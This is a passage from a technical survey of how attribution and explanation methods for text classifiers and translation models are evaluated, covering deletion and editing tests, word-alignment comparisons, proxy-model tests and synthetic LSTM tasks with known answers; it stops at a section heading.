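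An explanation can agree with human labels without being faithful to the model. Jin and colleagues, like Murdoch and colleagues before them, also compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words model. Arras and colleagues had already objected to this comparison in 2019 because such a model ignores order and context, which an LSTM can use. A method that correctly showed an LSTM's use of order could score lower as a result. Jin and colleagues also asked people which explanations would make them trust BERT more. This test, like agreement with human labels, measures how convincing the explanations are, and SOC beat ACD and gradient SHAP on it.

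### Documents with a known relevant passage

Poerner and colleagues avoided human judgements because people may not recognise what a classifier uses. In one collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns the name as a sign of that topic, but the human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

They instead built hybrid documents by splitting test documents into sentences, shuffling the sentences, and joining them in groups of ten. A classifier then assigned each group a class, such as "electronics". An explanation counted as a hit if its top word came from a sentence whose original document belonged to that class. They ran this test on Yelp reviews and posts from 20 newsgroups, using five small networks for each.

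In a separate experiment, networks predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and a hit meant that the top word was the verb's subject. The table gives the range of hit rates across the networks. Its last column counts only correct predictions.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
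| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84–0.90 | 0.60–0.89 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.61–0.84 | 0.60–0.82 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 |

The version of LIMSSE that fits the classifier's raw scores for sampled substrings came first on the hybrid documents for eight of the ten networks. The other two were Yelp classifiers. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that explains the difference from a baseline, did slightly better on an LSTM, and a version of integrated gradients did slightly better on a convolutional network.

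On the verb task, LIMSSE found the subject no more often than a rule that always picks the last word before the verb, and that rule was right 66–67% of the time. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across both kinds of task.

The newsgroup result is more informative than the Yelp result. Yelp has only two classes, so a random word from a Yelp hybrid is in the right kind of sentence about two thirds of the time. The Yelp labels are also imperfect, since a favourable review can contain a complaint.

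Hybrid documents keep every sentence intact, but they only test whether a method finds the right passage. A method could do this perfectly using only single words that strongly indicate a class. It scores no higher for showing that "not" came before "good".

### Predicting errors with negation

Lu and Datta tested order more directly in their OSV study of negation. They built 3,072 sentences such as "The movie is not good." from a template with four determiners, four nouns, two verbs, six adjectives (three positive and three negative) and two punctuation marks. Half of the sentences had "not", "never", "not that" or "never that" before the adjective, and the other half had "very", "pretty", "quite" or no modifier.

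The models tested were DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and StructBERT, a BERT variant with extra training aimed at word order. All four were trained on the treebank to classify sentiment. Each classified at least 99% of the template sentences correctly, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one over another.

The OSV scores did differ between the two phrases. In all four models, the position scores were high for "not bad" and smaller for "not good", where they were close to zero in BERT and DistilBERT. Lu and Datta attribute this to the negative tone of "not" itself. A classifier can label "not good" negative without using word order, but it has to combine two negative words to label "not bad" positive. BERT and DistilBERT thus resembled the order-blind twin, whose output depends on the order of "not" and "bad" but not on the order of "not" and "good".

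If so, these two models should misread a favourable sentence in which "not" comes after "good". Lu and Datta took the 1,536 sentences without negation and made five versions of each by adding a different phrase: "not as expected", "not like the other", "not gonna lie", "never gonna lie" or "never as expected". This gave 7,680 sentences, such as "The movie is good not gonna lie". They also tried putting a comma before the phrase and moving the phrase to the front.

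| Sentences | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, phrase at the end | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive, comma before the phrase | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive, phrase at the front | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative, phrase at the end | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Negative, comma before the phrase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative, phrase at the front | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

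The two models with almost no position score for "not good" lost 15 points on positive sentences, and the other two lost nothing. The negative tone of phrases such as "not as expected" cannot explain most of the drop, because the same phrases did little harm after a comma or at the front of the sentence. The models failed mainly when the negator stood right next to the adjective.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible heat map because scores from one set of sentences pointed to errors on new, readable sentences. Ordinary Shapley values for "not good" would not have revealed these errors.

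The evidence is limited to four models and one construction, and the scores were less reliable for negative sentences. BERT's accuracy on sentences like "The movie is bad not gonna lie" fell to 0.91, even though the position scores for "not bad" were high in every model, which might suggest that all of them would handle such sentences. A tester who already suspected the weakness could have found it by trying "good not" directly, but OSV was useful for identifying which order to try.

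### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Most comparisons of attribution methods use a simpler test. If a method has found the important words, deleting them should change the prediction quickly. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) describe a common form in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They mask tokens in steps of 10%, from none to all, starting with the highest scores, and summarise the model's performance across these steps by the area under the curve.

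Arras and colleagues ran an early word-deletion test in 2017. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 treebank sentences of at least ten words by setting the word vectors to zero. In sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first to see how fast accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first to see whether accuracy recovered. Deleting words by their layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores changed accuracy the most in both cases. The squared gradient did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences because it has no sign, so its lowest scores mark irrelevant words rather than words that count against the right answer.

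The 2019 comparison removed up to three words from the same sentences. In the table, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words chosen by occlusion scores based on the class probability.

| Method | Highest first, correct sentences | Lowest first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, raw score | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
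| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion scores highest, but Arras and colleagues point out that the test favours it because it scores words in almost the same way as the test does. This makes LRP's result more impressive, since LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. The rule that splits relevance equally between gate and signal did no better than chance. Position-aware LRP later used an equal split for rotary encoding, though a result for LSTM gates may not hold for transformers.

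Deletion is a weak test of order because it never changes the order alone. Removing "not" from "not good" changes the output from −2 to +2 in both the toy model and its twin, and removing "good" changes it to 0 in both. An explanation that ranks "not" first will therefore score equally well on both models, whether or not it reflects how they use order. The tests of position-aware LRP on IMDb reviews have the same limitation.

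Deletion also leaves broken text, so a changed prediction may show that the deleted words mattered, or only that the model handles fragments poorly. Atanasova and colleagues note the opposite problem too, citing earlier research which found that models can stay confident when only a few words remain and the text looks like nonsense to people.

### Replacing words with fluent ones

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced deletion with editing. They explained the predictions of Gemma-2b, a small language model that generates text one token at a time. Their test works as follows:

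1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Ask a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps so that the text fits the label that Gemma ranked second.
3. Check whether Gemma's prediction changes. If it does not, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method does better if the editor needs to change fewer tokens. The editors were two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. All three learned the task by restoring masked texts with a given label.

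To measure how unnatural the altered texts were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed how improbable 200 original sentences were under Gemma. They counted an altered text as unnatural if it was more improbable than 99% of these sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered treebank texts that were unnatural, as a range over three attribution methods.

| Change to the important tokens | Gemma trained on the task | Gemma trained to follow instructions |
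|---|---|---|
| Editor fills the gaps | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Delete them | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replace with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Replace with an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Block attention to them | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

For the instruction-following model, almost every masked text was unlike normal input. The figures for the other version were low, but its masked texts may have been just as unnatural. Training on one classification task can make a model's probabilities less sensitive to broken language, so this measure may not detect it.

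The choice of replacement also affected which attribution method looked best. For the instruction-following model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the methods, but the rankings from deletion, masking and blocked attention agreed poorly with one another and with those from the editors. A published ranking based on deletion may therefore not hold under another reasonable test.

The editing results also differ from the older LSTM results, where the length of the gradient did much worse than gradient times input. For the version of Gemma trained on treebank sentiment, the smallest editor had to mask an average of 33% of tokens when it followed the length of the gradient, 36% with occlusion, 41% with gradient times input, 44% with KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), 45% with random scores and 46% with integrated gradients. The gradient's length may do better here because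 an editor can use any influential position, even if the word there currently counts against the prediction.

Integrated gradients may have done badly because the set-up used only five points between an all-zero baseline and the input. The differences were smaller with the instruction-following model. Occlusion did best with the smallest editor on the treebank, at 41%, compared with 45% for random scores. On a task that sorted news stories into four topics, no method consistently beat random scores for this model.

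An edit may change Gemma's label through a shortcut without revealing why Gemma assigned the original one. Editing also leaves the unmasked words in their original order. It can replace "good" with "dull" or fill a gap with "not", but it does not compare two arrangements of the same words.

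## Tests in machine translation

A sentiment classifier makes one prediction per review, but a translation system makes a new prediction for every word it writes, and each prediction needs its own explanation. Explaining a translation of $N$ words from a source sentence of $M$ words therefore takes an $M \times N$ matrix of scores. Each prediction, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, also depends on two texts, the source sentence $x$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$, which is the part of the translation already written. Languages also order their words differently, so the third output word often does not come from the third source word.

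Most of the tests below used encoder-decoder networks, and the studies from 2017 to 2020 describe systems of that period.

### A verb that moves

The English clause "because she reads the book" becomes "weil sie das Buch liest" in German, where "weil" (because) sends the verb "liest" (reads) to the end. Suppose a model translates word by word, with two exceptions. It uses "book" to choose the neuter article "das", and when it has already written "weil" it holds back the verb. A correct matrix of source scores for this model would look roughly like this:

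| Output word | because | she | reads | the | book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sie | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| das | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Buch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| liest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A method that follows only position would put all its ones on the diagonal. It would trace "das" to "reads", "Buch" to "the" and "liest" to "book", so three of the five rows would be wrong. But without "because", the German is "sie liest das Buch", which has the same word order as the English, so the diagonal would be almost perfect. Language pairs with similar word order, such as English and French, are therefore a weak test for this fault.

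A method can also ignore word order. In German, "The dog bites the man" is "Der Hund beißt den Mann", and "The man bites the dog" is "Der Mann beißt den Hund". A bilingual dictionary correctly links "Hund" to "dog" in both. But the model had to use the order of the English words to choose which noun to write first, and the links do not show this. Most translation tests can detect a method that follows position, but not one that ignores order.

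### Comparing scores with word alignments

In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered the source sentence and used the resulting changes in the translation to estimate how strongly each output word depended on each source word. The result is a bipartite graph, whose links run only between source words and output words. The method aims at faithfulness, since it uses the system's own behaviour, but the graph has no link for the arrangement of the source words. Comparing an explanation with the graph could therefore expose a diagonal matrix, but not a method that ignores order. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019), He, Tu and colleagues considered the causal method's scores so similar to attention weights that they used attention in its place.

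Another standard of comparison is word alignment, in which people mark which source and target words translate each other. The usual measure is the alignment error rate,

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of links a method proposes, $S$ is the set of links the annotators are sure of, and $P$ contains $S$ plus the links they consider possible. If the sure links in the example pair each word with its dictionary translation, the diagonal matrix gets two of the five links right and has an error rate of 60%.

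Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that attention between decoder and encoder is unsuited to word alignment because the network computes it before choosing the output word. After "weil sie", the model could write "das" or, wrongly, "liest". The attention weights are the same for both, although the two words come from different source words. A gradient starts from the probability of one particular word, so it can differ between "das" and "liest".

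The tests covered gradient times input, with and without SmoothGrad's averaging over 30 noisy copies of the input. In forced decoding, the network had to produce a human translation whose alignment people had already marked. In free decoding, it produced its own translation, and automatic alignment tools supplied the reference alignment. The table gives error rates for German to English, in percent.

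| Network and setting | Attention | Gradient times input | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, forced | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional, free | 27.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 |
| LSTM, forced | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| LSTM, free | 33.6 | 35.9 | 20.5 |
| Transformer, forced | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |
| Transformer, free | 50.2 | 76.7 | 26.6 |

For comparison, GIZA++, a program built only to align words, had an error rate of 21.0% on the human translations. Averaging the attention weights over noisy inputs usually made them worse, so averaging did not help by itself. On the transformer, the unsmoothed gradient was far worse than attention, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the transformer's output being highly nonlinear around any one input.

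These results mostly concern plausibility. The annotators marked which words mean the same thing without seeing the model. In the worked example, they would link "das" to "the", so a method that correctly ranked "book" first would be marked wrong. In another example, the reference translation left out the German word "nur" (only). An older, unsigned gradient score rated "nur" as important for the output word "should", while gradient times input gave it a large negative score. The signed score is better for alignment, because annotators link only words that translate each other. But a word that strongly counts against an output still influences it, so leaving that word out does not make an explanation more faithful.

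Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because an error can come from the translation model, the explanation method or the ambiguity of alignment itself, and their experiments could not separate the three. They recommend simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement, which Ding and Koehn used two years later. Alignment can detect a method that follows position if the languages differ in word order, but it cannot detect one that ignores order, because matching words with a dictionary would pass the test except where a word occurs twice.

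### Masking the important source words

He and colleagues tested whether the words that integrated gradients identifies as important matter to the quality of the translation. They computed integrated gradients for every pair of source and output words, using 300 steps from a baseline of zeros. Their transformer translated "It has always taken place." as "Elle a toujours eu lieu." In this example, "always" contributed 0.72 to "toujours", while "place" contributed 0.42 to "eu" and "taken" only 0.24. The larger contribution from "place" makes sense because "avoir lieu" is an idiom for "take place".

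They then added up each source word's scores over the whole translation and masked up to five of the words with the highest totals. Masking five words lowered BLEU on Chinese to English by 55% for the transformer and by 64% for a recurrent network. The transformer's drop was more than 4 BLEU points larger than when they masked random words, and about 1 point larger than when they chose words by attention. Integrated gradients also performed best when the researchers deleted the words or replaced them with others of the same part of speech, and in tests on English–French and English–Japanese in both directions.

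A simpler method masks each word in turn and measures how much the BLEU score drops. It did better when one word was masked but worse when two or more were, even though it had access to the human translation.

This is a rough test of faithfulness, because BLEU compares the output with a human translation and not with the model's earlier output. It provides little information about order, because adding up the scores discards which output word each score belonged to. In the German example, the totals for the five source words are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 in the correct matrix and 1 each in the diagonal matrix. These totals are nearly alike, although three of the diagonal matrix's five rows are wrong.

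The totals were useful for detecting untranslated words. In 500 Chinese sentences, ten annotators marked 553 words that the model had failed to translate. Such words should have contributed little to the translation. Selecting the 15% of words with the lowest totals identified them with an F1 score of 0.342, compared with 0.192 for masking one word at a time and 0.119 for attention. The accuracy is modest, but the method detected real translation errors without using the labels.

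He and colleagues also compared each kind of word's share of the importance with its share of the text. In English to Japanese, punctuation had 25% more importance than its frequency would suggest, and prepositions 17% more. They conjecture that punctuation separates groups of words and so helps the model rearrange them into Japanese order, but they did not test this by moving the punctuation or the groups. They also found that words with several translations are more important. This follows partly from how importance is calculated, because such words can receive credit from more output words.

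### Predicting the model's own words

Some output words align to no input word, so alignment cannot test explanations of them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a Chinese sentence puts a clause about a crowded airfield next to one about flight delays. The English translation joins the clauses with "as a result of", which corresponds to no Chinese word. Unaligned words made up 4.7 to 9.2% of three test sets.

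Li and colleagues replaced the human standard with the model's own predictions. Their test has four steps:

1. For each word the model predicts, let the explanation method pick the $k$ most important source words and the $k$ most important prefix words.
2. Collect these picks over a whole training set, each paired with the predicted word.
3. Train a small proxy model to guess the predicted word from the picks alone.
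4. Measure the proxy's perplexity on new sentences. A lower value means that the picks contain more of what is needed to reproduce the model's choice.

The table gives perplexities for a German–English transformer with $k = 1$, so each proxy saw one source word and one prefix word.

| Model that guesses the word | Occlusion | Gradient length | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
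| Original model, other words masked | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |
| Bag-of-words proxy | 5.8 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 131.2 |
| Recurrent proxy | 5.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 126.7 |
| Self-attention proxy | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |

The first row shows why they trained new models. The original model had not been trained on sentences reduced to two words, and it failed with every method. Occlusion performed best in all their experiments with trained proxies, including those on three larger datasets. Unsmoothed gradient times input performed very poorly, which fits its 77.7% error rate in the alignment test.

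The two standards can rank methods differently. On a large Chinese–English dataset, gradient length beat attention on perplexity (16.5 against 27.3), but attention had the lower alignment error (42.1% against 49.3%). Li and colleagues see no contradiction, since perplexity measures faithfulness and alignment measures agreement with people.

Their measure comes closer to faithfulness than alignment does, but the source words that an explanation method picks can contain information the model did not use, because the method has access to the model's predicted word. A method could ignore the model's computations, look up the predicted word in a dictionary and always pick its source counterpart, and the proxy would still guess well.

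The test also requires almost no information about word order. For occlusion, the bag-of-words proxy came within 0.3 points of the best proxy. With only one source word, there is no source order to preserve, so a method that ignores order would lose nothing. A method that follows position would do badly wherever the two languages order words differently, since "book" does little to help predict "liest".

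### Training a student on attribution maps

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation of one network helps another learn to translate. They gave score matrices from a trained teacher network to an untrained student, which learned from 220,000 sentence pairs per language. The student combined each matrix with its own attention scores by adding, averaging, multiplying or replacing. Multiplying usually worked best.

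The next table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation with multiplication. The student had to reproduce a human translation in the first column of results and the teacher's translation in the second. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero inside the attention layers and measures how much another token's vector changes.

| Scores given to the student | Human translation | Teacher's translation |
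|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 66.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |

Random matrices lowered the first baseline's score to 23.0, and nearly diagonal ones lowered it to 21.6. The nearly diagonal matrices reduced performance even for French to English, where word order is similar. So the test detects maps that only follow position.

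The gain of 20 BLEU points is far more than a better explanation of the source could produce. It is this large because Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each matrix from the correct translation and also gave the matrix to the student at test time. The matrix for "weil sie das Buch liest" links the fifth output word to "reads", so the student receives the German word order along with the scores. The researchers call this an oracle setting and treat the BLEU values only as relative, but even the relative values may measure how much a matrix reveals about the answer.

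Oddly, the scores also helped in the encoder's self-attention, which relates source words to other source words, although the matrices relate source words to output words. Such a matrix would fit the attention between decoder and encoder, but most of them made the translations worse there. The student therefore seems to have used the matrices as encoded information about the translation. The researchers suggest that the encoder makes this future information available to the whole sentence.

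A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Another transformer learned to predict the teacher's matrices from the source and its translation. The rate at which its top three source words matched those in the teacher's matrices correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU. The most useful explanations were thus those a transformer could most easily reproduce, which is a different property from faithfulness.

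Using the teacher's translation as the target, as in the second column, brings the test closer to a measure of faithfulness, but the hint remains. A dictionary-like method that ignored word order would do well in both columns, because its matrix would still show where each output word came from.

Attention's ranking changes with the test. It did worse than smoothed gradients on alignment, integrated gradients on masking and occlusion on the proxy test, but came first or second in most of the student experiments. The four studies also used different networks and versions of each method, and together they give no single ranking of methods.

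### What the prefix contributes

In the worked example, the matrix of source scores does not explain why "das" comes before the verb. The model puts the verb later because it has already written "weil", which is in the prefix rather than the source.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured both influences on one scale, using LRP. They start with the score of the most probable next word and treat it as a total of 1. As this relevance passes back through the decoder, some of it crosses into the encoder at every layer, because every decoder layer draws on the encoder's output. The part that crosses continues down to the source words, and the rest reaches the prefix words:

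$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first output word has no prefix, so the source gets everything.

Voita and colleagues use a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. If the source contributes +3 and −2 to a unit and the prefix +1, the source gets 75% of the relevance, although the net contributions are equal. They chose this version because the heat maps looked unreasonable when negative contributions were also counted. The exact percentages therefore depend on a judgement of plausibility.

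They applied the method to English–French transformers and averaged the results across 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence marker. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

One experiment replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share fell sharply at every position, even where the unrelated prefix was only one token long. This resembles hallucination, in which a system writes fluent text that has little to do with the source. Ordinary training always supplies a correct prefix, so a model may never learn to rely less on a wrong one. A model trained on its own translations kept the highest source share when the prefix was wrong, which agrees with earlier, independent evidence that this kind of training reduces hallucinations.

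A method that scores only the source would miss the influence of the target words already written. Suppose that when the model writes "das", the contributions are 0.5 for "weil", 0.1 for "sie", 0.25 for "the" and 0.15 for "book". If we score only the source and rescale to a total of 1, "the" gets 0.625 and "book" 0.375. The explanation looks complete but omits "weil", which has the largest influence and is responsible for the word order. The rescaled scores could be the same even if the source's total share were 0.02 instead of 0.4. Nourbakhsh and colleagues stretch each output word's scores to run from 0 to 1, so their maps have this problem too.

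Integrated gradients scores computed only on the source still partly reflect the prefix's effect. In He and colleagues' French example, the scores for the final full stop add up to only 0.38. By completeness, this sum is approximately how much the source raised the full stop's probability compared with a blank source and the same prefix. A low sum may mean that the prefix had already made a full stop likely or that the model was unsure, and the scores don't show which.

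The split also does not measure word order, because a large share for the prefix can come from its words or from their arrangement. Aitken and colleagues' temporal part similarly mixes the effect of time with that of the words that usually occur then. Voita and colleagues also left languages with very different word order, such as English and Japanese, for later work. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that ALTI+, a 2022 method, traces source and prefix contributions through multilingual transformers, and that other researchers used it in 2023 to detect hallucinations.

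### Influence that passes through generated text

The split treats "weil" as an influence separate from the source, but the model wrote "weil" because the source contained "because". Much of the prefix's share may therefore be indirect influence from the source. This problem is larger in language models that reason step by step, where a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through a calculation the model writes before the answer.

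Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). An ordinary attribution method scores everything before each generated token, including earlier generated tokens. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to a total of 1. The results form a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of token $j$ on token $i$. To find the total influence, CAGE multiplies the scores along every path and adds up the paths:

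$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

In the German example, if "weil" depends only on "because" and "sie" only on "she", the influences on "das" are 0.5 for "because", 0.1 for "she", 0.25 for "the" and 0.15 for "book". "Because" now has the largest influence. A human alignment would not link it to "das", but it explains why the article comes before the verb.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up only the direct scores for the prompt. They used two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and treated sentences as units. One test inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of school mathematics problems. A good explanation was expected to spread credit fairly evenly over the original sentences, so the score was the fraction of them that got between half and one and a half times an equal share. With an occlusion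 method on Qwen 3 4B, CAGE raised the score from 0.191 to 0.442. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the three losses were small.

This is a plausibility test, since it assumes that the model needs every original sentence about equally. A second test, which is closer to a test of faithfulness, replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, from the highest score down, and measured how quickly the probability of the original answer fell. On this test, CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, which covered mathematics, listing facts, and answering questions from long passages. The average improvement was 16% on mathematics and 11% on the other two tasks, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

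A drawback of the rescaling is that every generated token's influence must eventually trace back to the prompt, with a total of exactly 1, even if the model would have written the same token after almost any prompt. Walker and Ewetz report that explanations became much less faithful when they dropped either the rescaling or the rule against negative scores. But under that rule, a sentence that leads the model to reject an answer gets no score for that effect.

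CAGE respects token order by letting influence run only from earlier tokens to later ones, but it does not measure the effect of that order. The 0.5 for "because" does not separate the effects of the word's meaning, its place in the sentence and the German word order it triggered. The deletion tests left the remaining prompt sentences in their original order, so a method that ignored the order of those sentences could pass them.

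## Synthetic tasks with a known correct explanation

Researchers also test explanations on artificial tasks whose rule they chose. If a network follows the rule, they know which inputs an explanation should credit, and sometimes exactly how much.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer list. Each item is a pair of numbers, written here as a column. The relevant numbers are in the top row and the irrelevant ones in the bottom row:

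$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & n_a & 0 & n_b & 0 \\ n_1 & n_2 & 0 & n_4 & 0 & n_6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The target is $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other, where $n_a$ always comes before $n_b$ and their positions are otherwise random. For addition, the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5. For subtraction, they lie between 0.5 and 1. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single hidden unit and a linear output layer. The LSTMs learned from 10,000 lists of 4 to 10 items and made almost no errors on 2,500 new lists of 13 or 14 items.

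For addition, each relevant number's correct score is its own value. For subtraction, the scores should be $n_a$ and $-n_b$. In both tasks, all other items should score zero.

Only subtraction tests word order. An addition network can ignore the order, but in subtraction the sign of a number's score depends on whether it comes first. With 0.9 first and 0.6 second, the output is 0.3 and the scores are +0.9 and −0.6. If the numbers swap places, the output is −0.3 and 0.9 scores −0.9.

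The table gives the average correlation between each score and the number it was assigned to, and the share of total absolute credit that went to the two relevant items. The four LRP rules differ in how they divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies.

| Method | Addition: first, second | Share | Subtraction: first, second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1 | 100% | 1, −1 | 100% |
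| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition (CD) | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| LRP, split by size | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |
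| LRP, split by signed value | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |

Four methods were almost perfect on addition, but only two remained so on subtraction, where occlusion and CD failed. Testing only addition would have missed these failures.

Arras and colleagues think occlusion failed because the network had always seen two relevant numbers in training and became unreliable when one was missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of occlusion's credit went to irrelevant items, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. Blanking any item also gives the network an unfamiliar input, since every item in training had one non-zero number. They suspect CD failed because the gates were close to their limits, where CD's linear approximation is inaccurate.

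A subtraction task tests whether an explanation responds to input order, but not whether it attributes the output to that order. Suppose one model subtracts the second number from the first, and another always subtracts the smaller from the larger. For 0.9 followed by 0.6, gradient times input gives +0.9 and −0.6 for both models, although only the first model uses the order.

### Networks with weights set by hand

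Even when a trained network gives the right answers, we may not know how it computes them. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by choosing every weight in the LSTMs by hand.

The simplest network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Its single hidden unit adds a fixed amount for each "a" and subtracts the same amount for each "b", so letter order makes no difference. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients correctly gave a's positive scores and b's negative ones.

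LRP gave no credit to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. In "aabbb", the first four letters bring the count back to zero, so the last "b" gets all the credit. In "bbbaa", the count never returns to zero, so the earlier letters keep their credit. The scores therefore depend on the arrangement even though the network's output does not, which violates the first half of order response. The problem grew worse as the gates came closer to fully open. At a setting where the network was already 100% accurate, LRP gave these stretches no credit in 22% of test strings, and with the gates still further open, it did so in nearly all.

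Another task does depend on order. The network must decide whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with other letters allowed in between. The string "acb" counts because "a" comes before "b", but "ba" doesn't. Hao built two networks that classify every string identically. One keeps seven running counts, four of letters seen and three of letters that complete a pair. The other works like a simple machine that stores only its current state and the last letter it read.

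The methods explained the two networks very differently. For the counting network, most methods credited the letters that formed a pair, though LRP left out the first letter of each pair. Occlusion and gradient times input gave no credit to either "a" in "aacb", because removing one leaves the other. For the state machine, gradient times input and LRP gave all the credit to the last letter whenever they explained the class the network had chosen. This looks like extreme position bias, and it hides the earlier letters that had put the network into its current state.

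Hao measured these failures by repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better. The plain gradient here is the sum of a letter's derivatives.

| Method | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
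| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Deletion is a fairer test here than on sentences, because a string with a letter missing is still a valid input. Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did little better than chance on the other, so its success depended on how the network worked. Occlusion did reasonably well on both, but for an odd reason on the state machine. Blanking a letter returns the machine to its starting state, which erases the effect of all earlier letters.

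The last task was to predict which closing bracket a string needs next. For example, "([" needs "]". The network stored unclosed brackets in a stack and used the top one. The three gradient-based methods gave every bracket a score of zero because the network's units were saturated. LRP, which had done badly on the state machine, correctly highlighted the matching bracket.

### Finding a repeated symbol

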